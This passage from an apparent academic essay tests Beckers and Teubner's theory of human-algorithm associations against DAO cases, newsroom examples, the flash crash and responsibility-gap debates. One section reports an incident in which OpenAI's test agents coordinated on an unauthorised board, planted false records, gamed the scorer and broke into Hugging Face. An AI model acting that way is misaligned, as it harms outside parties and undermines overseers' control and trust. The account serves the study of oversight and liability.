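| Distributed competences | The user decides | The surgeon decides | Depends on the newsroom's rules | Holders vote and programs execute |

A user and a chatbot do not normally form an association, however long they talk. If the conversation reinforces the user's false beliefs, as Dohnány and colleagues fear, their contributions may be impossible to separate, but outsiders still see a person with strange views. A different social arrangement could make them an association. Suppose a novelist and a chatbot write a series of books under an invented name, and readers come to expect a certain style and outlook from that name. People would then attribute the work to the name, and the novelist would have to write the next book to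 suit it.

The surgeon and the robot divide the work much more clearly. Usually the surgeon controls the instruments from a console while the robot steadies and scales the movements, which is skilled use of a tool. If the robot stitched a wound by itself, the surgeon would be delegating a task, which the principal-agent model already covers. The hospital may well be a collective actor, since patients sometimes say that "the hospital" made a mistake, but it had that status before it bought the robot.

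The same problem is clearer in the newsroom, which can satisfy every mark. Readers attribute the accusation to the newspaper, the staff divide the work, the company owns the archive, and editors have authority over reporters. A newsroom with typewriters and a paper archive could satisfy every mark too, so the marks show that a group is organised but not whether the software is one of its members.

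A DAO is the most useful of the four because its members may not have founded a company to which a court could simply attribute the DAO's acts.

### Ooki DAO and Lido DAO

US courts have considered whether a DAO can itself be a defendant. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, accused Ooki DAO of operating an illegal trading platform. The caption of the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* names the DAO as the defendant. The CFTC (2023) announced that the judge had ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website, and had banned it from trading. The agency called the decision precedent-setting because the court held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act.

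The Act's definition of "person" includes associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts as well as individuals, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*. The court found that the CFTC had alleged enough facts to show that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association. Since this was a default judgment, nobody had argued the DAO's side at a trial.

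Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* reports that the agency defines such an association as a voluntary group of persons, without a charter, who come together by mutual consent to promote a common objective. In the CFTC's view, a token holder joins by voting. The code is therefore a way for people to join and act together, not a member itself. If a holder set up a program to vote automatically, the same reasoning would presumably make the holder the member.

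The plaintiff in the Lido case, Andrew Samuels, had bought Lido's tokens on an exchange and lost money. He claimed that the tokens were unregistered securities and that Lido DAO was a general partnership whose partners included several large investment firms. The defendants replied that Lido DAO was only software and could not be sued, according to Midpage's case summary, *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024).

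In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Chhabria (2024) ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss, a stage at which a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support the claim. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports that the judge found the allegation of a partnership sufficient, relying chiefly on the argument that the investors had "meaningfully participated" in governance. He let the claims against three investment firms continue but dismissed those against a fourth, Robot Ventures. The ruling did not establish that Lido DAO was a partnership, and *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that the case could still fail.

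In California, an association of two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners is a general partnership, even if they did not intend to form one. Here, too, only persons can be members. The defendants described Lido as software, while the complaint described a group of people using software to run a business. The court accepted that the complaint's description could be correct, but did not treat the combination of people and code as a new kind of actor.

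Both cases support part of premise 4. A court can treat a loose group as an actor even if its members never registered a company or do not know one another. But neither case extends this to groups with algorithms as members. Most of a DAO's programs carry out fixed rules, so they are not autonomous in Teubner's sense. The blockchain also records how each account voted, so an observer can separate one account's vote from the others even without knowing who owns it.

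A DAO can therefore have the marks of a collective actor without dense interaction, while a user and a chatbot can interact densely and still lack those marks. Beckers and Teubner write that people attribute acts to the hybrid in "condensed interaction", as if dense interaction led to the marks. Since either can occur without the other, evidence for premise 2 does not count as evidence for premise 4.

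### Creating an actor or recognising one

Teubner holds that attribution creates the actor. If so, a court cannot justify attributing a wrong to an association by saying it is already an actor. If the association had to be an actor beforehand, its own properties would justify the court's decision, and Teubner would need to say what those properties are.

Teubner's lecture offers some support for both answers. He derives an actor's identity from the surrounding society, but he also says that social systems treat an entity as a person only if there are credible signs that it can communicate. He denies that such persons are mere fictions, because each has to maintain contact with real processes outside the communication. Without those processes, it could not reply to anyone who attributed decisions to it.

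Company registration suggests how to combine the two. Registration creates a legal person, so there is no earlier fact about the company's personhood for the registrar to get wrong. But legislators can still have good or bad reasons for allowing registration. On this reading, premise 4 proposes a status for associations, and its defenders have to show that the status would be useful.

Attributing acts to an association can also help it develop the abilities that attribution assumes. If readers keep holding a newspaper to what it has published, the paper has reason to keep an archive, appoint a corrections editor and check new stories against old ones, all of which make it better at answering for its acts. Teubner similarly says that persons acquire a biography, in which they learn and accumulate experience. But in the newsroom this happens through people who care what readers think. Blaming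 a group of reporters and software would improve it only if someone in the group, or the software's supplier, responded to the blame.

Lido suggests that a court decides what legal status to give a shared activity, but that the activity must exist first. The plaintiff had to allege that people had taken part in running a common business, and a defendant could contest those facts at trial. A plaintiff who wanted to sue reporters and software as one association would similarly need to show something about how they worked together, not only that no individual was to blame.

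Beckers and Teubner say little about how people outside the association see it. One could test this by asking readers who they think accused X, then telling them how much of the work software did and asking again. If they still named the newspaper, the social expectations on which the theory depends would support treating the existing organisation as the actor. The tribunal in Moffatt v Air Canada similarly attributed the chatbot's error to the airline.

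### Where an association begins

Beckers and Teubner mark no boundary in their range from interaction to association. Suppose Maria uses name-matching software once to check a spelling, then starts using it every day. Later the newsroom stores every reporter's corrections in a shared database. Finally, the editor rules that nobody needs to recheck a match that the software scores above 95%. The division of labour begins on the first day and the pooling of resources begins with the database, but the software has no authority to settle anything until the editor's ruling.

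The ruling makes the newsroom look most like an association, because the software's answer now settles whether an account belongs to X. But it also makes the newsroom look like a case of delegation, because an identifiable editor gave the software a defined task. When competences are clearly distributed, an observer can tell who was supposed to do what, as the principal-agent model requires.

This creates a tension between the marks and dense interaction, because a clear division of labour gives a group distinct roles, while dense interaction makes contributions inseparable. Beckers and Teubner can reply that distinct roles may still have a combined effect that nobody can divide, as when a looser software setting and laxer checking together raise the rate of false accusations. That reply works for effects that are not the sum of separate contributions, but it works less well for mutual adaptation,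 in which the roles themselves may blur as each side takes over the other's judgments.

Sociologists can avoid a sharp boundary by treating agency as a matter of degree. Werner Rammert distinguishes three levels, which Teubner lists as causation, contingency and intentionality. In *Where the Action Is*, Rammert (2008) also asks why people should not regard a "hybrid constellation" of human actors and non-human agents as a particular kind of collective actor. A graded account suits research, but a court needs a cut-off to decide whether an association is liable.

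The DAO cases show how hard it is to determine who has joined an association, even when the members are human. The CFTC counts a token holder who votes as a member, while the Lido ruling depended on "meaningful" participation. Critics quoted by DL News feared that even a forum post could be enough. Eric Goldman's blog adds that a later buyer of tokens who became a partner could face almost limitless exposure. A rule for human-algorithm associations would also have to determine who has joined, as well as whether an algorithm's output had enough influence to turn a group of people into a hybrid.

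Beckers and Teubner blur the boundary further when they discuss legal status. They treat a network as looser than an association, but their preferred solution gives the algorithm in an association the status of a "network node", and they describe the people who would be liable as participants in a "human-machine network". If a loose network is enough, many ordinary relationships between a business and its software suppliers would qualify.

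### The existing firm

A simpler explanation of the newsroom is that the actor is the newspaper company. It has a name and a legal identity, readers have expectations of it, and most algorithms that make consequential decisions work inside some organisation. On this explanation, the association adds nothing unless it includes different members or helps explain something that the company alone does not.

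*Die De-Organisation von Organisation?* ("The De-Organisation of Organisation?"), a German conference paper, raises a difficulty for this view by asking whether organisations still make their own decisions when they use self-learning algorithms, and how far people can hold them responsible as collective persons. If a bank's software rejects a loan for reasons that no employee could give, the rejection can still count as the bank's judgment, strange as that may seem. The bank chose to let the software's output count as its answer, and it can reconsider the application when the customer complains. Organisations have also long acted on calculations that few employees understood.

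Organisations also shape what algorithms do. *The Organization in the Loop* (2024) studies predictive policing in Germany and compares it with hospitals. It argues that an organisation's goals, its internal divisions and the conflicts between its goals both enable and restrict algorithms. An analysis of only two reporters and their software would therefore leave out much of what determines how they work together, such as the newspaper company's deadlines and its fear of lawsuits.

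The association does have different members from the newspaper company. For purposes of liability, Beckers and Teubner include producers, programmers and traders along with the people inside the hybrid. The association therefore leaves out the newspaper's sports desk but includes the company that supplied the software. Luhmann's conditions fit this group poorly, because the reporters and the supplier's programmers do not describe themselves as a unit, and no reader attributes the story to them jointly. Readers may attribute it to the newspaper, which is an actor, but Beckers and Teubner need the association to be the actor.

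The case for counting an association as an actor is stronger when the work spans several firms. In the Panama Papers investigation, many news organisations shared documents and software through a consortium, but each published under its own name. If the shared work had produced a false accusation, attributing it to one newspaper would have left out much of how the mistake arose. The consortium had a name and could speak for itself, so outsiders could address it as a unit. But it was an organisation of journalists, and it could be called the actor without counting its software as a member.

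Kropp and Renner (2026) offer an account without a single actor in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, which is about networks of people and machines in therapy. They call responsible action that people and machines produce jointly "co-agency", and argue that nobody can attribute responsibility to discrete actors, human or digital. Beckers and Teubner would agree that the reporters and the software did not make the accusation as separate actors. But they combine the two into one larger actor, which Kropp and Renner's reasoning also seems to rule out. A person whom the newsroom has wrongly accused has a practical reason to prefer Beckers and Teubner's approach, since a single actor is easier to sue than a relationship between people and machines.

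### Two theories of technology and society

Ochs objects that the book combines two incompatible theories. It follows systems theory and places technology outside society when discussing swarms of interconnected algorithms, but its discussion of associations relies on Latour's actor-network theory, in which people and things belong to the same networks. He calls this use of social theory selective and at times close to inconsistent.

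Teubner's earlier lecture offers a way to reconcile them. For Luhmann, a social system consists only of communications, so people are outside it just as machines are. Teubner accepts this and describes a "person" as a mask within communication, to which others attribute acts. People and algorithms can both have such masks, and both influence the communication from outside. Teubner can therefore treat them alike without mixing technology into society. But software is then a member of an association only in the sense that people attribute contributions to it, which is much weaker than Latour's idea of a person and a thing acting together.

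Ochs thinks lawyers need not worry about the inconsistency, because the legal scheme applies social theory instead of developing it, and the resulting framework for liability seems coherent. He is right that a court could apply most of the rules without having read Luhmann or Latour. The rules set out who pays and under what conditions, and judges can assess them by their consequences.

The choice of theory still affects which rules apply. Beckers and Teubner separate associations from swarms by asking whether people and algorithms communicate, and they classify the 2010 flash crash as a swarm because society was merely exposed to the algorithms. Yet in their own account, a trader helped to trigger the crash by spoofing, which means placing false orders to induce other traders' algorithms to follow. He based his orders on how he thought those algorithms would predict the market. That comes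 close to what Teubner calls double contingency, and a court that accepted the comparison would have reason to doubt that the crash was attributable to the algorithms alone.

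## How the risks of a collective differ from those of an assistant

Beckers and Teubner separate assistants, associations and swarms because they think each exposes people to a different risk. They write that the risks of an association are "qualitatively different" from those of an assistant. If the risks differed only in degree, courts could handle associations by adjusting their existing rules for delegation.

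### Three definitions

Autonomy risk is the risk that an algorithm, given a task, makes a wrong decision that its user could not foresee or control. Association risk is the risk that a human-algorithm association makes a harmful decision that nobody can trace to any one member. Interconnectivity risk is the risk that many algorithms acting on one another cause harm without human participation. In 2018 Teubner called interconnectivity risk "network risk", which is easy to confuse with network liability, the later proposal for associations.

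A harmful decision by an algorithm or a group falls under one of three risks. If anyone can trace the decision to a particular algorithm, it falls under autonomy risk. If not, it falls under association risk when people took part in the interaction that produced it, and under interconnectivity risk when they didn't.

Beckers and Teubner would have courts consider the three in this order and leave whatever the first two do not cover to a compensation fund. A case therefore counts as an association partly because the claimant could not prove delegation. If new evidence later identified the algorithm at fault, the same case would be reclassified as delegation.

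### One accusation in three arrangements

Suppose Maria asks an AI assistant to search a set of leaked documents and report to the tax authority anyone who has hidden income. The assistant confuses X with another man of the same name and sends an accusation against X. Maria learns of it from X's lawyer. She could not have predicted this mistake, but she could have told the assistant to send nothing without her approval. "Control" in the definition of autonomy risk must therefore mean control over how the algorithm decides, since users can often still control whether its decision takes effect.

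The newsroom accuses someone only if the software flags them and reporters review the flag and approve the accusation. Tested alone, the software wrongly flags 10% of innocent people. Reporters who review the same files without the software wrongly approve accusations against 10%. If these errors are independent, the newsroom will falsely accuse 1% of innocent people (10% of 10%).

But suppose the reporters approve 80% of the software's wrong flags. The same misleading documents may lead both to the same mistake, or seeing a flag may make the reporters less careful. The newsroom then falsely accuses 8% of innocent people, although testing the software and the reporters separately still gives 10% for each.

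Bots can link a person to a crime without anyone writing an accusation. For example, one automated account correctly posts that X's company appears in a leaked register. Other accounts combine names and topics that are already spreading, and tax evasion is popular that day. Soon X's name and "tax evasion" appear together wherever people look him up.

Suppose each post that links the two produces, on average, 1.2 more. Starting from one post, the expected total after 20 rounds is about 225. Deleting one of a thousand equally active bots would lower the average only to about 1.199, so the posts would keep multiplying. If the platform slowed reposting enough to bring the average to 0.9, the expected total would never exceed 10.

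| | Assistant | Newsroom and software | Bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error arises | In one program's decision | In how flags and reviews combine | In how bots reinforce one another's posts |
| What evidence can show it | The files the assistant opened and the message it sent | A test of reporters and software together on cases with known answers | The platform's record of all the posts and their timing |
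| Who could have prevented it | Maria, by approving messages first, or the developer | The editor, by testing the combination, or the supplier, by reducing wrong flags | The platform, by slowing reposts |
| Whether closer supervision of one party helps | Yes | Usually, but it can backfire | Hardly, if that party is one bot |

### A difference of kind or of degree

The newsroom example is the best reason to think that the risks of a collective differ in kind from those of an assistant. Testing the software and the reporters separately cannot show whether a newsroom falsely accuses 1% of innocent people or 8%. Someone has to test them together, whereas for an assistant it is enough to test one program.

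Supervising one party can still reduce false accusations, even though neither party's error rate revealed the problem. If the supplier halves the rate of wrong flags and the reporters behave as before, false accusations fall from 8% to 4%. If the editor instead gets the reporters to approve only 20% of wrong flags, false accusations fall to 2%.

Supervision can backfire when one side reacts to the other. Suppose the supplier reduces wrong flags slightly, from 10% to 9%, and the reporters, hearing that the software has improved, approve every flag. The rate of false accusations then rises from 8% to 9%. If the software had sent accusations without review, the same improvement would have lowered the rate from 10% to 9%. Mutual adjustment therefore creates a risk that simple delegation does not, at least when the user does not review the assistant's work.

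However, the same faults can occur inside an assistant. Suppose a company sells a single program in which one component flags suspects and another reviews the flags, with the same error rates as in the newsroom. Testing each component separately would miss the problem, as it did with the software and the reporters. Yet a user who delegated the investigation to this program would face autonomy risk, because the wrong decision comes from one algorithm. The difference is that the company can be expected to test its program as a whole. In the newsroom, the supplier may never see how the reporters use its software, so the publisher has to test the two together.

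Foreseeability does not distinguish the risks of a collective from those of an assistant either, because Beckers and Teubner's own rule for assistants applies only to errors that no programmer could foresee or explain.

Better records would show that some apparent collective failures were one agent's mistake, and therefore failures of delegation. Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog in 2026, considers systems in which one AI agent divides a user's request among agents built by other companies. The coordinating agent chooses the others while it works, so no person selects the combination. Srinivasan argues that without a record of what passed between the agents, a victim would find it nearly impossible to show which one caused the harm. She proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff, stating which agent acted, what instructions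 it received, what it produced and who built it.

A log would not have this effect in the newsroom with the 8% rate. It would contain thousands of flags and approvals, and perhaps no single judgment careless enough to count as a fault. But an editor who knew which accusations had proved false could see from the log that reporters had approved 80% of the wrong flags. If the newsroom then carried on as before, the editor would have knowingly accepted the risk.

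The risks therefore differ in kind in what someone has to examine to find the fault. Association risks may still be foreseeable and preventable, and the difference depends partly on where one sets the boundary of a product.

### The flash crash

Beckers and Teubner's example of interconnectivity risk is the flash crash of 2010. They argue that the trading algorithms reacted to one another so fast that no person could intervene, and that a court therefore cannot demand the foreseeability and individual fault that negligence requires. The US authorities' search for a responsible actor led to Navinder Sarao, the trader accused of spoofing, but Beckers and Teubner dismiss that search as futile.

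Their account of the crash conflicts with their own category of interconnectivity. They say in a footnote that a case with human involvement belongs under the rules for assistants or associations. But they also accept that Sarao's spoofing triggered the crash, and a trader who places false orders is surely involved. They also introduce interconnectivity as a situation in which algorithms "act correctly individually", which cannot be true of an algorithm that places false orders.

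They could answer by distinguishing what started the crash from what spread it, since they call the algorithms' interdependent operations its "immediate causes". On this reading, "without human participation" means only that nobody took part while the algorithms were reacting to one another. The crash then fits that description, but so does almost any fast automated process, including one that somebody started on purpose to cause harm. A court could hold that person responsible for starting it without identifying every algorithm that made the damage worse.

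The crash is too fast for people to intervene once it starts, but that does not rule out prevention. Beckers and Teubner themselves suggest that a regulator could order trading firms to program delays into their systems. If delays would work, people could have reduced the danger beforehand. As with the bots, whoever sets the rules of the market can do much more than the user of a single algorithm, who can do little.

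### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended them to work in isolation.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found one another on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

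Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to pass anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked.

Part of this effort rested on the agents' mistaken assumption that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers, and the attack grew out of their attempt to get around this supposed check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

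The agents divided the work. The one that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger budget. This newer agent issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments from this coordinator, directly or through others. Agents also developed conventions for who "owned" shared work and who could pause it or veto a step.

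In one case, a shared file disappeared while the agent that owned it was not responding. Another agent had a copy, but by convention only the owner should write to that location. The agent with the copy looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent for taking over and wrote that it would hold off making changes and keep watch. The conventions worked less well in another case, when an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier step and went ahead when none of them replied.

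The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The investigators caught several errors in that analysis and suspect that it may have made the agents being studied look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The existence of the board and the scale of its use are more certain than any particular account of how the agents organised themselves.

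### Neither an association nor a swarm

The agents did not form an association in Beckers and Teubner's sense, because no people took part in their discussions. But they had the features of a collective actor more clearly than the newsroom does. They divided the work, pooled tools and information, and gave particular agents authority over particular decisions. Observers also treated the group as a unit. OpenAI calls it an "automated agent collective", and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says that the agents "built an organization".

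Teubner originally included people in the hybrid because software needed their ability to communicate. This reason hardly applies to agents that ask one another questions, reply, object and give orders in writing. Beckers and Teubner could therefore extend the association to groups made up only of machines, but they could then no longer use human participation to distinguish associations from swarms.

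Some features of the incident suggest a swarm. Beckers and Teubner say that a swarm arises from chance encounters, and many agents found the board by accident while looking for a way around their tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack were also copies of one internal model, much like the similarly programmed algorithms in the flash crash. Of 533 agents using the board before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

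But Beckers and Teubner also describe a swarm as a "collectivity without a collective", which is neither a formal organisation nor a network. These agents do not fit that description, because they used messages to build an organisation with coordinators, assignments and vetoes. The messages alone would not rule out a swarm, since Beckers and Teubner deny only that people and algorithms communicate in one, not that algorithms can signal to one another.

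Teubner's 2018 version would cover the incident more easily. In his Oxford summary, he applied network risk to any case in which many autonomous algorithms are interconnected in a multi-agent system. The law would define the affected group as a "digital problem area", whatever its cooperative, organisational or technical structure. This definition covers both the trading algorithms and OpenAI's agents, but it leaves out the difference between them, which is that the agents were organised. Slowing the whole system down may be the best remedy for trading algorithms that merely react to one another. With an organised group, a supervisor could also cut off the coordinators or close the channel they use.

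A simpler possibility is that each agent was an assistant that went wrong. OpenAI had given every agent its task, so there was an identifiable user, and Beckers and Teubner ask about delegation first. Since OpenAI ran all the agents, a court could identify the principal without knowing which agent took which step. It would still have to decide whether OpenAI could have foreseen what they did. On this reading, the incident belongs under autonomy risk, even though hundreds of agents acted together.

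This conclusion depends on there being a single operator. Srinivasan's systems combine agents from several companies, so a court would have to ask whose agent did what. She points out that a California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but does not say which company is responsible when several companies' agents interact. If the agents on the board had come from a dozen companies, interconnectivity would have been a more natural description.

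The count of 1,200 agents is also open to question, because most were copies of the same model and could be counted as one algorithm. But the copies had different tasks, budgets and information, disagreed about what to do, and sometimes undid one another's work. It makes sense to count them separately when explaining how they coordinated, though it may make more sense to count them as one when asking who trained the model badly.

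### Collective ability and collective fault

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed working alone. Some experiments depended on agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. An isolated agent would have had nobody to pass that information to. The coordinator that had received the first agent's notes often assigned a long-running agent to find others with little budget left and persuade them to take such risks.

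Wrongdoing, by contrast, was visible in the individual agents. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their tasks and joined anyway. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also tested an automated reviewer that it uses in its commercial products on a set of the agents' runs, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

The incident differs from the newsroom case, in which everyone took due care. The agents' ability was collective, but checking them one at a time would have revealed much of the fault. Association risk concerns a harmful decision that nobody can trace to any one member, so a group's greater power to cause harm does not establish it by itself. That power still matters when deciding how much harm to prepare for, because a company that tested only single agents would have underestimated what its agents could do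 together.

OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into a path of attack that someone assessing each weakness separately may miss. Like the newsroom example, this supports testing whole systems, but it concerns how a defender can overlook a danger rather than whether each attacker did wrong.

People at OpenAI had also seen parts of the problem earlier. Agents left one another messages during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to agents using a shared service as an improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI restricted the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Those in charge of incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages between agents were. *OpenAI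 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

Training had also encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and later found that in rare cases they had learned to improvise other channels when the tool was switched off. In one training run that contributed to the main model, unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data that OpenAI had not meant them to share, rose sharply. The claim that interconnected algorithms cause harm "without human participation" is again true only of the interaction itself. People took no part in the July discussions, but they had designed the training, chosen the tasks and turned off the safeguards that would normally apply.

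### What the records could show

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident suggests that Beckers and Teubner go too far when they say that interconnectivity makes it "impossible from the outset" to determine which algorithm was individually responsible. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and could trace almost any message on the board to the agent that wrote it. They estimate that their set of agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

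The investigators had the records, but analysing them took about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and they still could not check much of the analysis by hand. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that agents had planted while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious ones but could not rule out subtler ones. For a victim with less access and less money, such a group's contributions might be inseparable in practice, even though the information needed to separate them exists.

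Srinivasan's proposal would help less here than in the chains of agents she has in mind. A log of every official handoff would not have recorded the board, because the agents were never supposed to communicate. An investigator would need records of each agent's full activity and a way to notice that messages in an unexpected place were connected.

Even a court that wanted to treat these agents as a collective actor would have struggled to find that actor and hold it to account. A newspaper that has published a false accusation still exists when X's lawyer writes to it, and can correct the story. But the 11 agents that investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped running by early on 12 July. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day, and OpenAI told the company a week later whose agents they had been.

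## Whether individual responsibility runs out

Beckers and Teubner's sixth premise is that no person and no single algorithm meets the conditions for responsibility when an association causes harm. Philosophers made a similar claim about learning machines years earlier. They use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that someone seemingly should answer for, but for which no individual meets the conditions for responsibility.

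### Prediction and control

The debate goes back to *The responsibility gap*, in which the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that nobody can fairly answer for what a learning machine does. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict its future behaviour, even in principle.
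3. They are therefore not responsible for the harm it causes.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

One of his examples, as Champagne (2025) recounts in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, is a lift that learns to reduce waiting times. The lift's maker may be able to prove that the program will eventually settle on the best behaviour, but cannot predict what the lift will do in a given situation.

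The argument depends on how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. The lift's maker cannot know that it will leave a sick man waiting on the fourth floor next Tuesday, but can foresee that it will sometimes keep people waiting too long, and can program a maximum wait. Step 2 is true of particular events, while step 1 is plausible only for kinds of harm. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm, not the exact way it came about.

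The newsroom's editor likewise cannot predict that the software will confuse X with his namesake, but knows that it will confuse some people with others. The false accusation would fall into Matthias's gap only if it came from a kind of failure that nobody had reason to expect. An unfamiliar interaction between reporters and software might qualify, but only the first time it caused harm.

### Four kinds of gap

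In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) object that the debate treats several problems as one. They distinguish four forms of responsibility and argue that AI can undermine each in a different way. The last column of the table applies these forms to leaked tax documents.

| Form of responsibility | What it involves | How a gap could arise |
|---|---|---|
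| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong one intended, knew about or could control | Nobody could have predicted or prevented the accusation against X |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | Maria cannot tell X why the software flagged him |
| Public accountability | A public body's duty to explain its decisions to a public forum | A tax authority relies on software whose supplier keeps its workings secret |
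| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm beforehand | The programmers think false accusations are only the reporters' concern |

Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think gaps in culpability can arise without any learning machine, because large bureaucracies and companies already divide decisions among so many people that each may have an excuse. This is usually called the problem of many hands. AI adds participants and makes some steps harder to understand. In a road crash, for example, those involved might include the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers.

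They give several reasons to worry about gaps in culpability. People who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People may also turn their anger on a scapegoat when it has no proper target.

Beckers and Teubner propose a new wrongdoer because they can find no individual one, so their premise 6 requires a gap in culpability. If network liability worked as they intend, X would receive compensation, but not an explanation of why the newsroom accused him, and the liability would not make the programmers care about false accusations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that new legal tools are enough "legal solutionism". They warn that lawyers who propose new liability regimes may underestimate the importance of keeping people morally responsible.

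### Whether the gap exists and whether it matters

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but see little harm in them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this when engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can, for each person as well as overall. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the question in dispute, because lawyers are still debating what reasonable care involves for AI, whereas engineers already know what it involves for bridges.

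Peter Königs, whom Champagne quotes at length, also accepts that gaps may arise but thinks "we need not be too concerned about them". A manufacturer, programmer or operator who was negligent, reckless or malicious is to blame however autonomous the machine was, so a gap remains only where nobody behaved badly.

Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as an event that troubles nobody is not a calamity. This shows at most that a gap is regrettable. Königs could agree and still deny that a gap justifies banning a technology or inventing a new kind of wrongdoer.

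Champagne also objects that nobody can foresee and limit what an autonomous robot does. But he uses "autonomous" in a strict sense that resembles free will, and writes that nobody has yet built robots that can make their own decisions. In the newsroom, the supplier can test the software, the editor can restrict what it does, and either can withdraw it. Champagne's defence of the gap therefore applies to hypothetical machines and gives little support to a claim about newsroom software.

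Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include new technological entities. This argument helps defenders of individual responsibility less than it seems to, because people might adapt the process by starting to hold associations responsible.

A textbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), also denies that autonomous systems necessarily create a responsibility gap, and distinguishes such gaps from problems of evidence. If you step in chewing gum, somebody is to blame for dropping it, even though you will never find out who. In a true gap, nobody would be to blame. The chapter counts the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster as a problem of evidence, because several people were to blame and only their shares of the blame are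 hard to determine.

Beckers and Teubner's newsroom example has two versions. The version in which proof is missing resembles the case of the gum on the pavement. Only the version in which everyone behaved correctly contains a responsibility gap, and even then the newspaper might be at fault as a group, as Copp argues.

### A claimed proof

In *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint from April, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that individual responsibility fails in some groups of people and AI systems. If they are right, premise 6 follows from the structure of the group and no longer depends on finding a real example.

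They represent responsibility for an outcome as shares, which can go to software as well as to people. A legitimate way of sharing it must satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: a member has a share only if its action affected how likely the outcome was.
- Foreseeability bound: a member's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given the member's action and what it knew at the time.
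- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

The proof also needs an assumption about how the software chooses its actions. Part of the time it follows a policy aligned with what people want, and otherwise it follows its own. If x is the weight of its own policy, the probability of any action is:

(1 − x) × (probability under the aligned policy) + x × (probability under its own policy)

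Tibebu and Shemtaga call x executive autonomy. Epistemic autonomy, e, measures how independent the software's beliefs are of its supervisor's. It is 0 if knowing the supervisor's beliefs removes all uncertainty about the software's, and 1 if it removes none. The product x × e is the software's compound autonomy. If a group has several AI systems in feedback loops with people, only the lowest product counts.

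Finally, the group must contain a loop in which people and software influence each other, as when Maria reviews flags and the software learns from her reviews. If the software sends Maria flags but never reacts to what she does, the theorem does not apply. Tibebu and Shemtaga also assume that the loop settles into a single stable state.

Under these conditions, they claim, no way of sharing responsibility satisfies all four axioms if compound autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members, both human and artificial, in the smallest mixed loop. For Maria and the software, n = 2 and the threshold is 0.5. The software's executive autonomy of 0.8 and epistemic autonomy of 0.7 give it a compound autonomy of 0.56, which is above the threshold.

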